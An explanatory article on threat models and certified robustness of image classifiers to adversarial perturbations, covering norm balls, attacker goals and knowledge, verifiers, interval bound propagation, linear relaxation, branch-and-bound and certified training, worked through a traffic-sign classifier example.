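# Threat models and certified robustness of machine-learning classifiers to adversarial perturbations

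## Adversarial perturbations and what a robustness certificate says

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which assign an input to one class from a fixed list. Researchers can attack a classifier and report how often it withstands the attacks. They can also prove, for a given input, that no alteration within a stated set changes the predicted class. Such a proof is called a certificate. The standard example for both kinds of work is a car that photographs a road sign. A classifier labels the photograph "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 80", and the label determines whether the car brakes.

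### Classifiers and the changes that mislead them

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function f that takes this list, x, and returns one score for each class. The predicted class, F(x), is the one with the highest score. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), sets up the problem this way.

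An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to cause an error. The threat model specifies what the attacker wants and knows. Rain and a dirty lens also change images, but no one chooses them to cause errors. An adversarial perturbation can be visible. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) distinguishes imperceptible perturbations from inconspicuous ones, which a person can see but has no reason to worry about. Its example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Any driver can still recognise the sign, but neural networks have failed on such signs.

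Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the phenomenon widely known in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would give a valid image a chosen wrong label, and they found a barely visible one for every network and sample they studied. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, trained with different settings or on different data. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas changes found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, left none.

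Other classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and some were attacked before neural networks were. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, used gradients to evade both neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field back to still earlier work on the security of non-deep learning. Researchers have since produced many attacks, defences and attempted explanations, but the weakness remains. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used a technique from 2016 to compute perturbations on publicly available models, and found that the same images misled commercial vision-language models whose internals they could not inspect.

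### Measuring the size of a change

A proof must state exactly which changes to the input it covers, usually by limiting their size. Most work uses one of three measures of distance. For example, if an attacker changes a three-pixel grey image from x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) to x′ = (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), the difference is (0, 0.3, −0.4).

- The ℓ0 distance counts the changed pixels: 2.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length: √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
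- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.

A sticker on a sign is small in ℓ0 because it changes few of the image's pixels, but it can be large in ℓ∞ because it can change those pixels a lot. A faint tint over the whole image is large in ℓ0 and small in ℓ∞.

All inputs within a distance ε of x form a norm ball of radius ε. A common choice is an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255, which lets every number in the image change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Radii under different norms are not comparable. If all 3,072 numbers in a small photograph change by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74, so a certificate for an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 does not cover that change, even if it looks faint.

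### The robustness property

A norm ball is one example of a perturbation set, the set S(x) of altered inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. Robustness at x is then the statement

for every x′ in S(x): F(x′) = F(x).

A certificate is a proof of this statement, either absolute or with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. It applies to only one photograph, so a new photograph of the same sign, taken a metre closer, needs a separate certificate.

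The statement also doesn't establish that the prediction is correct. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) therefore distinguishes robustness from robust correctness, which requires F(x′) to equal the true label throughout S(x). For example, a classifier that returns "stop" for every image is perfectly robust, but it is wrong on every image with a different true label.

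A classifier is robustly correct at x if the smallest margin over S(x) is positive for every rival class, where the margin is the true class's score minus the rival's. Li and colleagues point out that attacks bound this minimum from above, while proofs bound it from below. An attack produces one x′ in S(x), and the margin there is an upper bound because it cannot be smaller than the minimum. If that margin is negative, the classifier is not robust at x. A proof method computes a lower bound, and if this is positive for every rival, the prediction is certified. Often neither happens, and robustness at x remains undetermined.

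### Clean accuracy, empirical robustness and certified accuracy

Three easily confused percentages describe a classifier's performance on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Empirical robustness is the share it still labels correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the label.

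*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports all three for two networks of the same architecture. The test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of attack methods.

| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
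|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| For certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The share of images on which a network is truly robust lies between the values in the last two columns. These values determine the share to within a percentage point for the network trained for certification, but for the other network it could be almost anything up to 42%. The figure of "about 0%" comes from a small check in which the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. This failure reflects how hard the network is to analyse and does not show that attackers can defeat it on every image.

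Gaining certified robustness lowers clean accuracy, here by almost 20 points. Training settings determine how much clean accuracy a network loses for the robustness it gains, so Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that comparing training methods at one setting each can mislead, and that researchers should compare them over the whole range of settings. For the sign classifier, lower clean accuracy means more misread signs when nobody is attacking.

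A weaker form of certified accuracy relies on guarantees that hold only with high probability. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) studies classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The certificate depends on how strongly the votes agree. Nobody can compute the vote exactly, so the paper estimates it by sampling and reports "approximate" certified accuracy.

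### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a small colour photograph contains roughly 10^3780 different digital images, since each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers can take 17 values. That is too many to test, so attackers search the ball for errors, typically by projected gradient descent. They repeatedly step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss fastest and pull the image back into the ball if it has left. This search tries only a tiny fraction of the images, so even if it finds no error, the classifier may still misclassify others in the ball.

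*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on an effect that disrupts the gradients attacks follow. Such defences look strong only until someone finds a way around the disruption. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that the measured accuracy of many seemingly reliable models later fell significantly under the more stringent AutoAttack. For a fixed network and test set, better attacks can only lower empirical robustness, while certified accuracy can only rise as proof methods improve.

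*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a verifier as a program that returns "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether the robustness property holds. The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. An attack can be used as a verifier that returns "true" whenever its search finds no error. Szász and colleagues observe that this procedure is complete, because the search cannot find an error where none exists. It is not sound, because it also returns "true" when the search misses an error. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, because it never confirms that the property holds.

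For safety, soundness matters more than completeness. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a sound method as one that prevents missed violations but may raise false alarms, and a complete method as one that prevents false alarms. Exact verification is NP-complete for common neural networks, so in practice the running time of known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete. When one of them returns "not verified", either the classifier is not robust at x or the method was too loose to prove that it is.

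A verifier can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) supplies test problems with errors hidden where ordinary attacks have trouble finding them, and these problems exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on the field's annual contest, describes a similar benchmark in which every instance contains an error, so any claimed proof likely indicates a bug. Rounding can also make the deployed system behave differently from the mathematical function. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the exact function need not hold for the deployed one.

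### A certificate worked by hand

One can do the whole calculation by hand for a linear classifier that separates only two signs. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get the score w·x + b. It predicts "stop" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. With weights w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −1, the image from before, x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.8), has a score of 0.8 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.9, so the prediction is "stop".

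The inputs with a score of exactly zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. The ℓ2 distance from x to that surface is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the weights, here √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The distance is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3.

A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂ = 3‖r‖₂. If r is shorter than 0.3, the score changes by less than 0.9 and stays positive. This holds for every such r, including those that are never tested.

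The bound is also exact. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary as −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂², which here is (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2), with length 0.3. A change 10% longer in the same direction turns the image into (0.18, 0.61, 0.58), which has a score of −0.09 and is classified as "speed limit". Comparing the radius with 0.3 is therefore a sound and complete verifier for this classifier and ℓ2 balls.

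The certificate guarantees nothing about perturbations longer than 0.3, but such perturbations don't always change the prediction. For example, (−0.2, −0.4, 0) has length 0.45, about 1.5 times the certified distance, yet it leaves the score at exactly 0.9 because the effects of its two nonzero components cancel. Other perturbations of the same length flip the prediction.

With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for each rival class, using the difference between the two scores and the difference between the two sets of weights, and take the smallest distance. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so certifying them requires other methods. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the formula repeatedly to flat approximations of the boundary, which gives an attack but doesn't guarantee finding the smallest change. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, the changes this attack found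 averaged about 0.2% of the image's ℓ2 length.

The ℓ∞ version of the formula divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights, here 5, and the certified radius drops to 0.18. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to give an early explanation of why such small changes work. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the most harmful direction, the score moves by ε times n times the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and an average weight size of 0.1, changing three inputs moves the score by 0.003, while changing 3,072 moves it by about 3. In their test of a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, shifting each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

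### Who chooses the set

The three-pixel classifier can be certified at x for an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25, but the property is false for an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius. It is also false if the attacker may replace the value of a single pixel, since darkening the third one from 0.8 to 0.3 brings the score to −0.1. The image and the weights are the same in all three cases, and only S(x) differs.

The mathematics gives little help in choosing the perturbation set S(x). *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) allows any rule that assigns a nonempty set of inputs to each input. If the set is very small, a certificate is easy to obtain but nearly worthless. A very large set makes the robustness requirement unreasonable. Li and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into uniform grey, so a stop sign and a speed limit sign could become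 identical. Sets between these extremes can describe faint pixel noise, stickers, glare or a tampered camera, and a proof about one of these may not protect against another.

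## How to write a threat model for a classifier

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and under what limits. It determines which perturbation set a certificate has to cover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a shared vocabulary for threat models as AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also ask where the attacker starts, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and how often they play.

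### Goal, knowledge and access

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals. Making the sign classifier misread a sign violates integrity, slowing it down until its answers come too late attacks availability, and reconstructing its training photographs attacks privacy. Robustness certificates concern only integrity. In the NIST vocabulary, an evasion attack changes the input of a trained classifier to cause an error, while a poisoning attack tampers with the classifier's training.

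A targeted evasion attack succeeds only if the classifier returns one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Turning "stop" into "speed limit 80" could cause a crash, while turning "speed limit 70" into "speed limit 80" probably wouldn't. A targeted certificate can also hold at a larger radius, because the proof only has to show that the true class outscores the target label, not every other label.

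A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may know, for example, the architecture but not the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warns that researchers use these terms in different senses, so it is safer to list what the attacker knows. The paper recommends granting at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. Few attackers will see the weights of a car maker's model, but Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box analysis as a worst-case test.

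The attacker's knowledge of the classifier matters less for a certificate than for an empirical test. Keeping the classifier's details secret can make a harmful input harder to find, but a certificate guarantees that the perturbation set contains no such input, so it holds even against an attacker who knows all of them.

The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Two of them, training data control and "label limit" (a restriction on the attacker's power to relabel training samples), matter only during training. The other four are control of the inputs at deployment, control of the model's parameters, control of the source code, and query access. Attackers who can see the classifier's scores can use them to estimate gradients. Those who see only the label can search along the decision boundary, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also attack a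 substitute model, and the result may transfer to the target. A limit on queries would be hard to justify for the sign classifier, because anyone who buys the car can show its camera as many pictures as they like.

### Starting point, order of moves and attempts

In most research, the attacker alters a random test image. A real attacker may be able to choose the image, for example by looking for the most faded stop sign in town. Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it applies to an attacker who can't choose. If a classifier has certificates for 90% of signs, an attacker who can choose will pick from the other 10%.

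The order of moves determines how much the defender can learn about the attack. A defender who moves second can collect examples of the attacker's method and train on them, but one who moves first needs a classifier that withstands whatever method the attacker devises afterwards. Gilmer and colleagues note that papers on detecting adversarial inputs often left the order unclear, and that later attacks designed to evade the detectors broke many of them. Certificates suit the harder case, where the defender moves first, because they also cover attacks devised later.

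Repeated attempts help even an attacker with no skill. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack," in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If a classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary road signs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 signs is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A social media site can limit attempts by banning a user after one forbidden upload, but a road sign stays in place and every passing car photographs it.

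### Five action spaces

The permitted changes are the hardest part of a threat model to specify. Gilmer and colleagues described five "action spaces" and looked for a realistic scenario for each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright filter |
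| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | Someone banned from a building wears a disguise that defeats face recognition without alarming the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content or function | A spammer composes an image that gets an advertisement past a filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

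Distance from an original matters only if the attacker starts with one. The pirate does, but the spammer designs the image from scratch. Even the pirate's changes can be noticeable, because viewers want to see the match and will put up with an odd crop. Physical limits are separate, so the thief may present any face to the phone but still has to build a working mask.

An attacker at a particular junction has to start from the sign that stands there. The allowed changes to it depend on who else will see it. If human drivers would report a strange sign, the altered sign has to be non-suspicious, but almost any change will do if the attack has to work only once, on an empty road.

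### Do norm balls describe a real attacker?

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it by at most ε in some norm. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also describes a "standard" threat model of this kind, but says it is unclear how this model applies to deployed vision systems.

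The first argument against these rules is that Gilmer and colleagues found no system where the attack had to be undetectable, which is why one row of the table is empty. An attacker may still benefit from a subtle change, for instance because it takes longer for anyone to notice. Norms are also a poor measure of detectability. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in every norm. Images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged.

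Attackers also have easier options. Making a subtle adversarial stop sign takes expertise, and the sign may fail to fool the deployed system, whereas anyone can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows them over. However, a missing sign and a misread one can have different effects. A car with a good map might notice that a stop sign is missing, but if it confidently reads the sign as "speed limit 80", it has false information to act on.

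Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence designed for a norm ball works outside it. They attacked the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which was designed for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, by changing only background pixels so that the digits stayed legible. Its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model. These images lie far outside the ball, so they don't contradict the defence's original claim, but they show that an attacker who only has to preserve the content can bypass the defence.

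Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of real attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, so more sophisticated attacks may have escaped notice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorts supposedly real-world cases into categories that include attacks for which the attacker would have to pass up an easier route, attacks that wouldn't achieve a realistic goal, and demonstrations by academics without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that look for intruders in network traffic,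 because outsiders can't see the gradients or easily query the system.

Defenders of norm balls reply that the restriction poses a research problem worth solving even if no attacker would obey it. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, draws this distinction. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture of a cat as guacamole. Nobody would carry out that attack, but it points to a fundamental weakness in all machine-learning models. Norm balls also make evaluation easy. A small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so researchers can score millions of altered images without having a person check them.

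Gilmer and colleagues largely accept this reply, as long as researchers present such work as machine learning and not as security. They report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant norm balls as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. But by 2018 the best methods optimised robustness in the chosen norm directly, and the gains didn't seem to extend to other threat models.

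Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, dissents on one point. Gilmer and colleagues hold that a defence which raises the ordinary error rate should count as making a system less secure, since it makes the test set attack easier. Goodfellow replies that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The choice should therefore depend on how often attackers are present. If that share is q, the expected error rate is

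(1 − q) × (error without an attack) + q × (error under attack).

In one comparison the paper reproduces, a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks was better than an undefended one only if q, the fraction of the time such attackers were present, was at least 7.1%. For a road sign, q is presumably far smaller. But the formula gives every error the same weight, and a misreading that an attacker has planned for a busy junction could do much more harm than an average one.

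A norm-ball certificate still holds for the set of perturbations it covers, and it becomes useful for security once someone shows that a physical or technical limit keeps the attacker inside that set.

### From words to a permitted set

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, express a threat model as a pair (d, ε). The threat function d(x, δ) gives each perturbation δ of an input x a number, zero or higher, and ε is the largest number allowed. The perturbation set is then

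S(x) = {x + δ : d(x, δ) ≤ ε}.

The constraint d(x, δ) ≤ ε describes the familiar norm ball when d is the ℓ∞ norm of δ and ε is 8/255. It can also express other limits. If an attacker may rotate a sign by up to 10 degrees, d(x, δ) is the smallest angle of rotation that changes x into x + δ, or infinity if no rotation does, and ε is 10 degrees. For a sticker, d can be the area of the smallest rectangle that contains every changed pixel. A requirement that changes be "content-preserving" is much harder to express this way, because nobody has a formula for whether a picture still shows the same thing.

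A threat function can fail by permitting unsafe perturbations, which change the true label, or by forbidding safe ones, which leave it intact. Muthukumar and colleagues show both failures with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and extra saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, leave the fruit recognisable, but another perturbation of the same size turns the picture into a different class. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the safe perturbations also includes the unsafe one, so a classifier that is robust over the whole ball must give a wrong answer somewhere in it. A smaller ball excludes the unsafe perturbation, but it also excludes the three safe ones.

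Projected Displacement (PD) measures the threat of a perturbation by its direction as well as its size. A direction is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For each unsafe direction, PD divides the distance the perturbation moves along it by the distance at which the label changes. The threat is the largest of these ratios. With a threshold of 1, the true labelling is itself robust, so requiring robustness never forces a classifier to be wrong.

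Computing this exactly would require the true label of every possible image. The practical version relies on training images instead. It selects 50 representative images from each class, treats the direction from x to each image x̃ of another class as unsafe, and places the limit halfway there:

d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(δ·u, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂), where u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂.

Take the three-pixel stop sign x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) and a single speed limit sign x̃ = (0.4, 0.9, 0.5). The difference is (0, 0.4, −0.3), with length 0.5, so u = (0, 0.8, −0.6) and the limit is 0.25. Three perturbations of the same ℓ2 length now get different scores:

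- (0, 0.2, −0.15) goes halfway to the speed limit sign and has a threat of 1.
- (0, −0.2, 0.15) goes directly away from it and has a threat of 0.
- (0.25, 0, 0) moves at a right angle to it and also has a threat of 0.

The example also has a weakness, because a direction counts as harmless if no reference image lies that way, even if it leads to a sign missing from the training data. Adding reference images reduces this problem but makes the function slower to compute.

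Muthukumar and colleagues tested the function on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They generated safe perturbations by applying 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost and compression, to 5,000 images at five levels of severity. The unsafe perturbations were differences between two images with different labels. No ℓ∞ threshold excluded the unsafe perturbations without also excluding many of the safe ones. A PD threshold excluded the unsafe perturbations and kept most of the safe ones, although severe weather effects often exceeded it. DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity, separated the two groups about as well. However, attackers can fool such networks too, and the sets they define are awkward to search. The comparison averages over many images, so it doesn't establish that the PD set is right for any particular image.

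They then attacked six published classifiers with perturbations that had to satisfy both an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and the PD limit. The strongest classifier's accuracy rose from 25% under the ℓ∞ limit alone to 32% under both. The weakest classifier's accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking the next weakest, which reached 13%. Some increase was inevitable because two limits permit fewer perturbations than one. They also used an attack designed for the ℓ∞ limit alone and adjusted its perturbations afterwards to meet the PD limit, so an attack designed for both limits might reduce accuracy further. These figures measure empirical robustness, not certified accuracy.

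The same method can use knowledge about the task. One variant counts only changes inside a mask drawn around the object. In one example, a corruption of the background alone scored 1.4 without the mask and 0 with it. For the sign classifier, such a mask would separate changes to the sign from changes to the trees behind it. Another variant requires less stability between classes with similar meanings, such as two breeds of dog. This variant would need care with road signs, because "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80" are close in meaning but confusing them is dangerous.

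### Three entry points to the traffic-sign classifier

In the running example, a car's front camera photographs the road. Software cuts out each sign and scales it to 32 by 32 pixels, which gives the 3,072 numbers used in the earlier calculations. A neural network labels the sign using weights stored in the memory of an on-board computer, and the driving software acts on the label. An attacker can interfere before the photograph is taken, while it travels to the network, or in the network itself.

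| Entry point | What the threat model must bound | Evidence that could justify the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and sensor | Area and position of stickers; brightness of projected light; number of sensors affected | Test-track photographs, road inspection records, measured attacks on the same sensors |
| Input data | Size of the change per pixel; number of pixels; angle, blur width, brightness and other transformation parameters | Camera noise measurements, compression settings, recordings of real drives, security tests of the data link |
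| Model and hardware | Number of altered bits; which weights or instructions they belong to; how long the change lasts | Memory error rates, fault-injection tests, checks on software updates |

If the attacker alters the physical scene, the bound must be converted from centimetres to pixels. A square sticker 10 cm wide on a sign 80 cm wide covers one eighth of the sign's width. If the sign fills an image 32 pixels wide, the sticker is 4 pixels wide and covers 16 pixels, or up to 25 if its edges don't line up with the pixel grid. The sticker can turn those pixels from black to white, so the bound should limit the area and allow any colour inside it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, in which researchers misled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers under varying physical conditions. A bound on the number of sensors an attacker can affect needs evidence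 that a single act cannot affect several of them. For example, a broken cable would affect only one of two cameras behind the same windscreen, but both cameras would photograph the same sticker.

The limits on changes to the input data depend on whether an attacker chooses them. Compression and sensor noise have limits that engineers can measure, and norm balls or parameter ranges can describe them well. An intruder who controls the data link has no reason to respect those limits and can replace the image of the stop sign with a clean photograph of a speed limit sign. The classifier would then label the photograph correctly even though the sign on the road is a stop sign. No certificate helps in that case, so the threat model has to exclude it and name the protection that justifies doing so, such as cryptographic authentication of the camera's data.

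For the model and its hardware, the perturbation set contains altered networks instead of altered images. If θ stands for the stored weights and T(θ) for the versions that an attacker can produce, robustness at x means that

for every θ′ in T(θ): F(x; θ′) = F(x; θ).

Counting flipped bits is not enough to define T(θ), because flipping one bit can change a weight slightly or by many orders of magnitude, depending on the bit's position. The NIST taxonomy covers control of the model and its source code but leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, so a threat model for the car's memory has to draw on both that field and adversarial machine learning.

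An attacker may also use two entry points at once, and certifying robustness to each one separately doesn't certify robustness to both together. The three-pixel classifier has a certified ℓ2 radius of just under 0.3 at the stop sign x. A sticker or a camera fault that shifts the image by 0.2 doesn't change the label on its own. If both shift it in the worst direction, the total shift is 0.4, the score drops from 0.9 to −0.3, and the classifier outputs "speed limit".

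## How certificates are computed for bounded perturbations

The threat model fixes the perturbation set S(x), and deterministic methods compute a lower bound on the margin over all of S(x). Randomized smoothing instead derives a certified radius from a vote over noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee is only statistical, but it works with almost any classifier, including very large ones.

### Interval bound propagation

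A typical network alternates between linear layers and ReLU units. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, usually adding a constant to each sum. A ReLU unit keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Interval bound propagation tracks the smallest and largest value that each number can take as it passes through these operations.

Kaulen and colleagues describe the first step for an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Each output of a linear layer has an interval centred on its value for the unaltered input, extending to either side by ε times the sum of the absolute weights that feed into that output. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the new interval. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for the margin.

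A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, let each move by up to 0.1, and let the margin be

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.9.

| Quantity | Value at the unaltered input | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Margin | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

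The lower bound of −0.1 is negative, so the method cannot certify the prediction. But no permitted input has a margin of −0.1, because the first term reaches 0 only when x2 is 0.5 and the second reaches 0.8 only when x2 is 0.3. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent even though both contain x2, and in a deep network the bounds get looser with each layer. The method is fast, needing only about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary prediction.

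### Linear relaxation

Linear bounds keep each quantity as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. In the example, neither x1 − x2 nor x1 + x2 can be negative, so both ReLU units return their inputs unchanged and the margin becomes

(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 0.9 = 2·x1 − 0.9.

The two occurrences of x2 cancel. Since x1 is at least 0.5, the margin is at least 0.1, which certifies the prediction. The bound is exact, because the margin is 0.1 when x1 = 0.5.

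A ReLU whose input can have either sign is harder to handle. If each input may move by 0.12 instead of 0.1, z = x1 − x2 ranges from −0.04 to 0.44, and ReLU(z) has a kink inside this range. Linear relaxation bounds ReLU(z) between two straight lines. The upper line joins the points (−0.04, 0) and (0.44, 0.44), where the range ends. The lower line can be α·z for any slope α between 0 and 1. A verifier uses the lower line where the unit raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces the margin.

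The unit raises the margin here, so the margin is at least

α(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 0.9,

and the smallest value of this expression over all permitted inputs is 0.2α − 0.14. A slope of 0 gives −0.14 and proves nothing, while a slope of 1 gives 0.06, the true minimum.

A large network can have thousands of such slopes. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes them by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make the verifier fail to prove a true property but cannot make it prove a false one. Other verifiers, such as PyRAT and CORA, use zonotopes, shapes that also preserve linear dependences between quantities.

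### Branch-and-bound

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately. In the first version of the example, where the inputs may move by 0.1, splitting lets even the interval method succeed. Cutting the range of x2 into n equal parts raises the lower bound to 0.1 − 0.2/n. Two parts give a bound of exactly 0, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. Four parts give 0.05, so the margin is positive on all four parts and therefore on the whole box.

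Splitting the input ranges works well when a classifier has few inputs. Halving the range of every number in a 32 by 32 colour photograph would produce 2^3072 boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on ReLU units instead. They consider separately the cases where a unit's input is at least zero and where it is at most zero, because the unit is linear in each case.

In the example with a radius of 0.12, the cases are:

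- If x1 ≥ x2, the margin is 2·x1 − 0.9, which is at least 0.06.
- If x1 ≤ x2, the first unit returns 0 and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.9. Over the full box this expression can fall to −0.14, but here x2 is at least as large as x1, so the margin is again at least 0.06.

The second proof works only because it uses the condition that defines the case. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique that includes these conditions in the bounds without solving a separate optimisation problem for each case.

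Branch-and-bound discards every case with a positive lower bound and splits the others again. It stops when no cases remain, when it finds an input that the network misclassifies, or when time runs out. Once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear on that case and exact bounds are available. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks given unlimited time. But 20 undecided units can produce about a million cases, so good bounds are important for eliminating most of them early.

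### Training a network for certification

Verifiers often cannot certify networks that were not trained for certification, even ones that resist attacks well. Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the training objective. For each training image, it computes lower bounds on the margins over the perturbation set and adjusts the weights to raise them. Interval bounds are popular because they are fast to compute, and training has to compute bounds millions of times.

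This lowers clean accuracy because the objective also penalises errors that exist only in the bounds, like the margin of −0.1 in the example. The network learns to avoid weights that make the intervals wide, even when those weights would help it recognise images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* describes an extreme case, in which an earlier certified-training method often produced networks with many weights at exactly zero.

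Newer methods reduce this problem by combining the interval objective with training on attacked images, then using a tighter verifier for the final proof. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks this way for VNN-COMP 2026 and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, limiting each image to 1,000 seconds.

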